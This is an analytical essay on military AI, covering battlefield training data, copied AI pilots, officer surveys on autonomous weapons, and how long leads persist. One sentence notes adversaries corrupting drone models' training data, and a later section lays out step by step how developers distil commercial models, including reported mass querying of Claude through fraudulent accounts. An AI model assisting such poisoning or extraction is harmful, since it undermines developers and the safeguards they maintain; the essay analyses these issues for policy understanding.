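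CSET's reasoning also casts doubt on one of the advantages Hegseth counted on. The Department of War's strategy lists data from two decades of American operations "that no other military can replicate". Much of that data must come from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, so even if rivals cannot replicate it, it would be of little use for training software to fight a Chinese fleet.

### Getting data from someone else's war

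The second premise is that rivals cannot easily get the improvement elsewhere. Ukraine has begun to offer it to its allies. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, called Ukraine's combat data one of its "cards" in dealings with other countries, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. On 12 March he announced that allies could train drone software on the data, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

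Britain signed the first agreement on 24 August. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the footage, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay. They pay nothing for access, but Fakti.bg reports that they must license any resulting software to the Ukrainian army. Denmark had joined by late November.

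British companies can thus train AI on combat data without Britain fighting a war or fielding an autonomous weapon. But they need Ukraine's permission, and Russia could not get the same terms. Developers also get footage in other ways. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Russia collects data too, and УНІАН says outsiders do not know whether it shares them with Iran, China or North Korea. If it does, the advantage belongs to groups of allies more than to the army that gathered the data.

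The terms of the British deal also suggest that data are not enough. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* promises Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies in return for access to its footage. Ukraine would have less reason to make this trade if it thought the footage alone would win the war.

### Skill that machines can copy

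Copying a trained AI system saves the cost of teaching the same skill again. With human pilots, an air force has to train each one separately. RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated in 2019 that bringing one US Air Force fighter pilot to basic qualification cost between $5.6 million on the F-16 and $10.9 million on the F-22. At the lower figure, training a hundred pilots costs $560 million. The training takes years, and the air force loses the skill when the pilot leaves or dies.

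An AI pilot may cost far more to develop than a human pilot costs to train, but each additional copy needs no further training, only an aircraft with a suitable computer. Leaving aside testing and maintenance, if the software costs F dollars to develop and a human costs c dollars to train, the software is cheaper once the force needs more than F/c pilots. At $5.6 million per human, a billion-dollar program would break even at about 180 pilots. The advantage is greatest for a force that wants thousands of aircraft or has lost many of its pilots.

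DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave an early demonstration in August 2020 with a contest in which AI programs from several companies flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The contest suited the program because it knew exactly where its opponent was and the fights involved only guns. DARPA later put AI in control of a modified F-16 and flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board.

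In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab tested Helsing's software for long-range combat, in which the opponent is usually too far away to see. The software flew a Gripen E fighter in three tests. By Saab's account, it carried out complex manoeuvres and told the pilot on board when to fire. The tests show that a skill learned in simulation can transfer to a real fighter, but they do not prove that the software would win a war, and they were arranged by the companies that make the aircraft and the software.

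In the Gripen tests, the software did much of a fighter pilot's work but left the firing to a person. An air force could copy that software to every aircraft and still keep a person in charge of firing, at least while a pilot is on board or a radio link works. Being able to copy the software therefore makes uncrewed aircraft more attractive, but it does not determine who chooses their targets.

If a simulator can teach an AI pilot to fight, a country at peace can train one too, and battlefield data become less valuable. *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says Ukrainian data offer experience that "no laboratory, simulation, or peacetime exercise can replicate". Both views may be right about different tasks. Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to simulate it closely, but it is much harder to simulate how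 a frightened soldier hides among trees, or what an enemy will do next month to fool a camera. The tasks that simulators teach best are also those where an AI is least likely to mistake a civilian for a soldier.

Copying a model also copies its mistakes. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every drone that runs the same model, so an enemy who discovers this can use it against the whole fleet. Human pilots differ, so a decoy that fools one may not fool another. Grossman and Goldman add that an adversary can attack earlier, for example by corrupting the training data. The owner can send a repair to every machine as easily as the original fault, so the outcome depends on whether the owner or the enemy notices the fault first. That is a good reason for Hegseth's interest in fast updates, but the risk of spreading a new fault is also a reason to test each update carefully, which takes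 time.

### The claim of decisive superiority

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that the first country to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts complete dominance for whoever has the technology and thinks the advantage would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire human-level general AI.

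Katzke and Futerman grant the claim only for the sake of argument, to show that a race would then be dangerous, and they spell out what it requires. Military capability would have to leap suddenly, because rivals could roughly keep up with gradual improvement through their own projects. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities in retaliation is not defenseless, however good the enemy's software is. Finally, rivals who saw the project coming would have to fail to stop it. Nobody has shown that all these conditions will hold, and the second is especially hard to meet, since a nuclear power needs only a few surviving weapons to do great damage to an attacker.

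Grossman and Goldman reject a weaker version of the claim, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. They write that AGI "does not provide advantage in warfare", and that a working model in the field always beats a better one still in the laboratory. The second point is nearly true by definition, because a model can't affect the fighting until it is fielded. It leaves open what happens when both sides field their models and one side's are far better. They also point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's powerful Mythos model in the spring of 2026. This is a good reason not to assume that only the largest model will do, but Mythos may still have found more. Aschenbrenner could also reply that he was writing about AI far beyond human ability, which their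 argument hardly addresses.

The claim of decisive superiority, even if true, gives armed forces little reason to build drones that search for their own targets. An AI system that broke nuclear deterrence would more likely do so by locating submarines or disabling command networks than by steering small drones. The largest models also need far more computing power than such a drone can carry. A government that believed the claim would have good reason to spend on data centres and researchers, and could do so while still requiring a person to approve every attack. Large general models could still speed up the development of autonomous weapons indirectly, for instance by labelling drone footage.

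## What soldiers and officers say in surveys

The officers quoted so far chose to speak or write, and people with strong views are more likely to do that. Surveys can reach officers who have never published anything. Researchers can also change one detail of an imagined weapon at a time and see whether the answers change. The main studies cover Americans and Australians, most of them cadets or students at military colleges.

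### Willingness falls as human control falls

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, analysed a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were between 18 and 24 when they took part in early 2019. The trainees said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The robot came in four versions, and the share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling rose with each:

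1. A human operator controls every function: 3 percent.
2. The robot is under human control but performs some preprogrammed functions by itself: 6 percent.
3. The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force within predefined areas: about 32 percent.
4. The robot meets common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon: about 47 percent.

The third figure is 100 percent minus the 51.7 percent who were willing or somewhat willing and the 16.6 percent who were uncertain. The fourth is the average of the three services' results, weighted by the number of trainees from each.

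In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9 percent of navy trainees, 48.2 percent of army trainees and 50 percent of air force trainees were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling, but the unwilling were not a majority in any service unless the uncertain are counted with them. Still, only 13.2 percent of all the trainees were fully willing.

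The answers about the third robot matter more for the claim that soldiers are unwilling than those about the fourth. Galliott and Wyatt compare the third robot to a semi-autonomous weapon. But under the American Directive, a machine that decides for itself when to use force within an area is autonomous, unless a person has already selected its targets. On that reading, a slim majority of these future officers said they would go to war beside an autonomous weapon.

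The wording probably made some trainees warier than they would be in practice. Twenty-seven of them were reluctant to deploy even with a robot that a human controlled completely. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that the same people would refuse to serve with equipment Australia already had, such as the Phalanx, an automatic defensive gun on ships.

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, found a similar pattern among much more experienced officers. In October 2023 he surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The armed services will choose future generals and admirals from this group. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which each scenario combines several features at random so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each one separately. The officers imagined that the US Army was using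 a new technology with AI in a major war against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which differed in nine features, from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings, according to *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's earlier summary for the Modern War Institute.

The table gives the average trust for some of these features. Zero is strong distrust, 1 is strong trust, and 0.5 is the midpoint.

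| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Keeps some human control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest of three levels of precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest of three levels of precision | 0.59 |
| Makes a high contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| Causes the largest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control. But the officers also trusted manually operated technology less than the mixture, so more human control did not always increase trust. Fully autonomous technology still scored above the midpoint on average, though that average includes harmless uses such as relaying communications.

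Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", meaning the deliberations of senior leaders. But the wording the officers read fits the battlefield better, and in his earlier article he described the same experiment as a study of trust on the battlefield. The experiment is therefore more relevant to weapons than its later title suggests.

### Strikes, accuracy and civilian deaths

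The officers were most wary of autonomy in lethal missions. In Lushenko's analysis, the combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 0.12. Human involvement in tasks such as intelligence collection or protecting troops raised it by about as much. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, with trust falling by 0.31 between the fewest deaths and the most. They were the only feature in the table that took average trust below the midpoint.

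In written comments, two officers objected to the same weapon for different reasons. One wanted precision above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable, a standard engineers could in principle meet. The other wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", an objection that better performance would not resolve.

Lushenko's conjoint design varied precision and autonomy independently, which helps to separate the two objections. The officers trusted fully autonomous technology less even when they were told that it was just as precise, so some of their reluctance concerned autonomy itself, or risks that the scenario did not mention. But raising precision from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 0.11, slightly more than full autonomy reduced it. If the two effects add up, a typical officer would trust a very precise autonomous system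 about as much as an imprecise system under partial human control. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, so it could also offset much of the trust lost to full autonomy.

The Australian trainees put accuracy and safety first too. Asked about risks, more than 86 percent rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important, 83 percent safety, 75.5 percent loss of human control and 59.4 percent accountability. The lower figure for accountability is awkward for the argument from responsibility, which Bradley and others treat as central, though trainees who have never commanded anyone may think less about blame than a general does. Among the possible benefits, between 83 and 89 percent rated reduced harm to Australian troops, allies and civilians as important. Only 26.5 percent said the same of lower costs, which defence planners often cite as a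 reason to buy autonomous systems.

In November 2023 Lushenko ran the same kind of experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. These younger Americans trusted AI-enabled technology more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether resistance will fade as these cadets replace their seniors, or whether the cadets will grow more cautious once they have to answer for mistakes.

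Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who call in air strikes, including joint terminal attack controllers, the specialists who direct aircraft onto targets near friendly soldiers. According to Lushenko's summary, these troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. The drones had human pilots, so the preference cannot have come from fear of a machine choosing the target. Macdonald and Schneider reported hearing drone pilots described as "coffee-drinking gamers" whose distance from the fighting had cut their emotional tie to the troops below. Soldiers who distrust a human pilot because he is far away may well distrust software more.

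Several replies disputed how much the preference meant. One in War on the Rocks cited the battle for Raqqa, a Syrian city the Islamic State group had held, where a unit commander described endless demand for drone air support even though other aircraft were available. War on the Rocks also published the argument that the respondents had little experience of drones, and that controllers who worked with drone crews came to trust them. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepted that the survey had exposed real limitations but predicted that troops would learn to trust the aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider had already written that better drones would not solve the problem.

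Heavy demand at Raqqa is good evidence that troops will use a weapon they rank second, but weaker evidence that they trust it, because a unit under fire may take whatever support it can get.

### When a rival already has the weapon

If the training advantage drives armed forces towards autonomy, news that a rival has adopted a weapon should make officers favour it more. Lushenko's conjoint experiment tested something close to this. Each scenario named another country that had adopted the technology, either an adversary (China or Russia), an ally (France or Turkey) or a partner (Israel or Saudi Arabia). He expected more trust when an adversary had it, but found no effect, with average trust around 0.65 whichever country the scenario named. Some officers felt less confident when an adversary was using the technology, and one explained that China might also have developed ways to counter it.

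This result is useful but narrow. Lushenko asked the officers about trust, which he defines as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably. A Chinese purchase is little evidence that an American system works, so officers had no strong reason to trust the American system more, though they might still have wanted their own country to buy it. Every scenario also described a war against a peer adversary, so all the officers were already thinking about a dangerous rival, and naming China may have added little.

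A separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month appears to point the other way. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers tended to trust the technology more if they believed that adoption by other countries compelled the United States to follow. This correlation between two opinions does not show that fear of a rival created the trust, because officers who already liked AI may have been readier to believe that their country needed it.

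Civilians may respond to rivals differently. Lushenko cites a 2016 study by Horowitz, which found that international competition could increase public support for developing and using fully autonomous weapons. The different results could equally be due to what was measured, since Horowitz measured support and Lushenko measured trust. Researchers could test directly whether rivals affect officers' support by telling one group of officers that China had fielded a searching drone, telling another group that it had not, and asking both whether their own service should buy one.

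### Supporting a system they do not trust

In his second experiment, Lushenko asked about support as well as trust, and the answers differed. He randomly assigned the war college officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that made or aided either battlefield or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. The officers then rated their trust and support from one to five.

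The officers reacted worst to AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3 percent lower. When humans oversaw the strategic AI, trust fell by 10.5 percent. But when AI made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 percent higher than in the baseline group, and the officers supported this AI significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and humans carry them out.

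He suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the finding and related research on cadets in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors present AI as essential to staying ahead of an adversary. Less troublingly, officers may also support adopting an unproven system so that they can test and improve it, even if they don't yet trust it in combat.

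Either explanation weakens the unwillingness claim. Its supporters assume that a commander who distrusts a weapon will oppose it, and many of these officers evidently did not. But minotaur warfare differs from an autonomous weapon. It covers machines that direct patrols of soldiers or formations of ships, and an officer might accept that while rejecting a drone that chooses whom to kill. The officers were also a convenience sample, made up of people Lushenko could reach, and he does not claim that they represent the American forces.

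### How cadets behave with AI advice

How much people say they trust a machine may be a poor guide to how they treat it when they have seconds to decide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a test of this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The description of the adviser also varied, from extensively tested to still in testing.

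The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. They did so about as often for AI advisers (6.5 percent) as for human ones (6.1 percent). This supports the view that evidence of reliability can persuade future officers, at least while they keep the final decision.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. After adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, they estimate that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. They cautiously attribute the difference to military education. But the civilians did the task three years earlier and most were not American, so military education may not explain all of the difference.

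Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost exactly the civilian rate, and they interpret this as aversion to algorithms. The figure is questionable because it is based on 516 trials, about the number of all the easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

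These results are some evidence against the idea that soldiers simply do what a computer tells them. Lushenko attributes that idea to earlier work, including Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 survey of Dutch defence ministry staff, and says his findings contradict it. He adds that a 2025 study of senior British officers found that they weighed largely the same considerations as his American respondents. However, the West Point task and most of the scenarios in the other experiments did not involve a weapon that attacks by itself. The third robot in the 2019 Australian survey is still the closest match to the searching drone.

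### From opinions to requests for weapons

The surveys support a moderate version of the first premise, that commanders dislike weapons they cannot control. Australian trainees were less willing and American officers less trusting when humans had less control, most clearly when the mission was lethal. Part of this dislike seems to be of autonomy itself, as the unwillingness claim requires. But the dislike is neither universal nor especially strong. About half of the Australian trainees did not reject the most autonomous robot, and a large difference in precision mattered as much to the American officers as the loss of human control.

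Most respondents also answered before AI guidance became common on drones in Ukraine. Since then, some officers may have come to trust it more after watching it work, and others less after studying its mistakes. None of the military samples included Russian or Chinese officers. Their attitudes matter as much to the dispute as those of Americans, because Americans fear that rivals will not share their reluctance.

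These studies do not test the second premise, that this dislike shapes what the services ask for. Cadets do not write requirements for new weapons, and most will not influence a budget for decades. War college students are closer to such decisions, but Lushenko did not ask them to choose between an autonomous weapon and something else their service could buy with the same money. An officer might distrust autonomous drones and still prefer buying them to buying another artillery battery.

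Troops' attitudes and Pentagon policy diverged where the two can be compared. The Pentagon was increasing its commitment to drones while Macdonald and Schneider were documenting ground troops' doubts about them and preference for crewed aircraft. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes remotely piloted and increasingly autonomous weapons as central to the Pentagon's strategy for keeping a technological edge.

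Junior officers' distrust could have more influence after a weapon arrives. Galliott and Wyatt warn that if platoon commanders do not trust an armed robot, their soldiers probably won't either, and the unit may ignore it or leave it behind regardless of official doctrine. Some American units did this with the Shadow drone. A service can therefore buy autonomous weapons that its troops avoid using, and a survey of those troops would better predict whether the weapons are used than whether they are bought. To test the second premise, researchers would have to survey the officers who draft requirements and then track what their services request over several years.

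## How long an early lead in military AI lasts

A force that dislikes autonomous weapons can wait to build them at little risk if it could match a rival's new system within months, but waiting is risky if catching up would take ten years. The length of a lead depends on how fast rivals can get the technology and how fast their forces can learn to use it. In military AI, learning to use the technology often takes longer than getting it.

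### Copying, capturing and buying

A follower that captures a weapon can skip much of the design work. Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in Soviet territory in 1944, and a Soviet copy flew in 1947. American engineers also worked from a foreign weapon, Iran's Shahed, when they designed LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that US forces took to the Middle East in late 2025.

AI software is easier to copy than a bomber, because a trained model is a file. An enemy who extracts the file from a captured drone can use the same model as the drone's owner. Encryption makes extraction harder, and the copy may be of limited use to the enemy. For example, Ukraine trained its models to find Russian vehicles, so they may be less effective at finding the Ukrainian vehicles Russia wants to hit, though the two armies share many Soviet designs.

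Followers can also buy parts. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, ran its AI on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and similar machines. Russia had evidently obtained the computer despite sanctions.

Some knowledge, such as how to fly drones under fire and avoid countermeasures, travels only with people. Kempkey and colleagues describe a working exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also cite reports that drug cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, although cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They say that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones to such groups so far.

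### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training a cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developers never need to see the teacher's code or training data. They need only its answers, which AI companies sell to the public. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that illustrates the usual steps:

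1. The developers choose a skill and collect questions that exercise it.
2. They put the questions to the teacher and keep the useful answers. The Shanghai team selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through problems before answering.
3. They turn the answers into training examples. The team used another OpenAI model to translate them and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
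4. They train the student to give the same answers. If x is a question, y is the teacher's answer and q(y | x) is the probability that the student would produce it, training lowers the average of −log q(y | x) over all the examples. The Shanghai team's student was a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
5. They test the student on new questions and go back to the teacher for more examples where it does badly.

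Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation undercuts the American military lead. He says the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anyone with a subscription can query those models, so controls on chip exports cannot stop a rival from learning from them. The rival may then have a close copy before the Pentagon has finished building the original into its own systems.

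There is good evidence that developers try this on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later the White House made a similar accusation, mostly against actors based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

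It is harder to say how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Elbaum concedes that its share is hard to measure and argues by elimination. The United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China about 15 percent, so he thinks Chinese laboratories had too little capacity to discover so much by themselves. The disparity is suggestive, but better training methods would also explain how they made this progress with less computing capacity.

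Elbaum's example of cheap distillation also overstates the saving. He cites a Stanford project from 2023 that produced a student model for $600, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama, which he presents as the teacher. But the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so Meta had already paid for most of the student's ability.

A student model also learns only what is in the teacher model's answers to the questions developers ask. According to The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation helps a country stay close behind the leader, but it offers no obvious way to overtake it.

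It also doesn't work on every kind of software. A rival can question a public chatbot millions of times, but it can't question the targeting software inside an American missile. Elbaum's argument is therefore strongest for planning, intelligence analysis and hacking, where armed forces may use general models fairly directly, and weakest for drones that search for their own targets.

To gain time, he proposes stationing Pentagon staff inside the AI companies and paying the companies to delay a breakthrough model's public release while the military integrates it. New models appear every four to six months, so he expects the United States to have the next one ready by the time a rival has copied the last. The plan works only if the military can integrate a model in a few months, and the Pentagon's record gives little reason to expect that. His other proposal, to train the models further on fresh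 data from the region where forces will fight, looks more durable, because outsiders could not query the resulting models in order to distil them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A follower can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it without permission, so it may not need to distil one. The strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese. Their lag behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, gives a rough idea of how long a general capability stays exclusive.

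Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated how far the best open models lagged behind the leading closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model to count as having caught up.

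Government testers have found similar or longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind. It looked only two months behind on the tests its developer had chosen to report. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking skills. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates.

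| Source | What it compared | Date (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability across many tests | January–May | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | Five fields, including some unpublished tests | April | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | September | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
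| Epoch AI | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter figures probably understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that these tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models also seem to lag further on long tasks. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack, though AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer such simulations.

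A joint government evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the newer Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. That explanation would fit the idea that distilled models copy common skills better than rare ones, though one model's results cannot confirm it.

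The gap may now be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that it could reach nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation.

A gap of this kind can last for years even though each capability spreads within months, because the leader keeps developing new ones. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year despite constant talk of China catching up. A country can therefore stay ahead indefinitely without ever having more than about eight months to exploit any particular advance.

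### Why weapons need not follow the same timetable

Neither side's small drones can carry the models in these comparisons. Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 specialised processors. On Mozilla's scale, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Drones usually run a small program that recognises a few kinds of object, and a force that trails in chatbots may be well ahead in training these programs.

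Small models improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance that frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and spotting a camouflaged gun through a shaking camera is a different ability from hacking.

The time it takes to turn a model into a working weapon can matter more than the lag in models:

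lead in the field = lag in models + follower's time to field − leader's time to field

Suppose a follower gets a comparable model eight months after the leader and needs 12 months to field a weapon that uses it, while the leader needs 24. The follower then fields its weapon after 20 months (8 + 12), four months before the leader. The American services could easily lose an eight-month lead this way, given the internal barriers that Steckler found. Hacking is closer to an exception, because the model itself carries out much of the attack and needs no airframe, factory or flight tests.

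### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. In his theory, a force's capacity to adopt an innovation depends on two variables. *Financial intensity* is how much the innovation costs, which is less if the equipment is cheap or civilian industry already makes something similar. *Organisational capital* is the force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz expects more of it in forces that experiment, define their purpose broadly and have had less time to develop internal groups that can block change.

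Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly when it requires both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change, so the first force to master it keeps its advantage for longer. His main example is the aircraft carrier, which few navies could pay for and fewer could learn to fight with. Rich established powers do well when the main requirement is money, but newcomers may overtake them when it is organisational change. Suicide bombing, for example, costs very little, but older armed groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while several younger ones did.

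A drone that searches for vehicles costs little because it uses commercial parts. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that first movers would struggle to keep their advantage if military AI stayed close to civilian AI, and would keep it longer if the important uses were exclusively military. Ukraine's experience fits the first case. The demands on a force's organisation are less clear. It must collect data, retrain software and get updates to the front, and an old, well-funded service may do this worse than a young one with little money.

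In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that catching up has become harder, at least for complex weapons. They say a modern fighter has so many interacting parts that engineers can no longer copy one from drawings and stolen files alone. Engineers also need know-how that comes from experience and that nobody has written down, such as how to make a jet engine's blades survive extreme heat. China obtained a lot of information about American stealth aircraft but still struggled to match the F-22, especially its engines.

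The F-22 example now also shows the limits of such a lead. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, which gave the United States a lead of about twelve years. But it built its last F-22 in 2011, and outside estimates suggest that there are now more J-20s than F-22s. The J-20 may still be inferior, but a rival can make up for lower quality with numbers.

The argument about complexity applies more to an AI weapon's hardware than to its model, because copying a model file doesn't take the experience that building an engine does. An uncrewed fighter needs both a model and an engine, along with sensors and radio links that work together, so its maker should keep a lead much longer than the maker of a small attack drone.

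### Broad use and human judgment

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which improve steadily and have uses throughout an economy. Such technologies change war broadly but late, because armies must first find uses for them, train people and rebuild other equipment around them. Navies had electric searchlights by the 1880s, but radio and radar, which changed naval warfare much more, arrived decades later. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the advantage goes to forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, even if another country invented it.

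If they are right, a year's head start in one military system matters little compared with a large supply of engineers, which is much harder for a rival to copy. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because installing software doesn't require rewiring a factory, but the training and reorganisation would still take time. *The Very Long Game*, a study of defence AI in 25 countries, found around the start of 2024 that most armed forces wanted AI to improve what they already did, not to give them new ways to fight, and that many imitate American military organisation. Followers can thus copy a leader's institutions, even ones that work badly, as well as its technology.

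Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay give a different reason to doubt that the best model decides the outcome. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) treats AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information. When prediction gets easier, the other things a decision requires become more valuable. If software can pick out every likely rocket launcher in a province, good data about the province becomes more valuable, and so do people who can decide which launchers are worth hitting and at what risk to civilians.

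Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation works well where the data are good and everyone agrees on the aim, as in routine logistics. Where the aim is clear but the data are poor, they warn of *premature automation*. A first mover is especially exposed to this risk because it has had the least time to collect data. Enemies will also use decoys and jamming to degrade the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before general models became good at planning, which looks more like judgment than classifying pictures does. They would presumably answer that a person still has to decide what the plan should achieve.

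### The Dreadnought and the tank

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. Its ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines made it faster and more powerful than any other battleship. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, so the lead lasted less than three years. Rivals could follow quickly because the idea was not secret. An Italian designer had proposed such a ship in print in 1903, and American designers were already working on their own. Gilli and Gilli use Germany's quick response as their example of how much easier imitation used to be.

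The new ship also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, as British critics complained at the time, so Germany could start the new competition almost level. Britain stayed ahead by building more, and when war began in 1914 it had roughly 50% more of these ships than Germany. Britain gained the most in the end, but far more because of its shipyards and budget than because it had the only dreadnoughts for three years.

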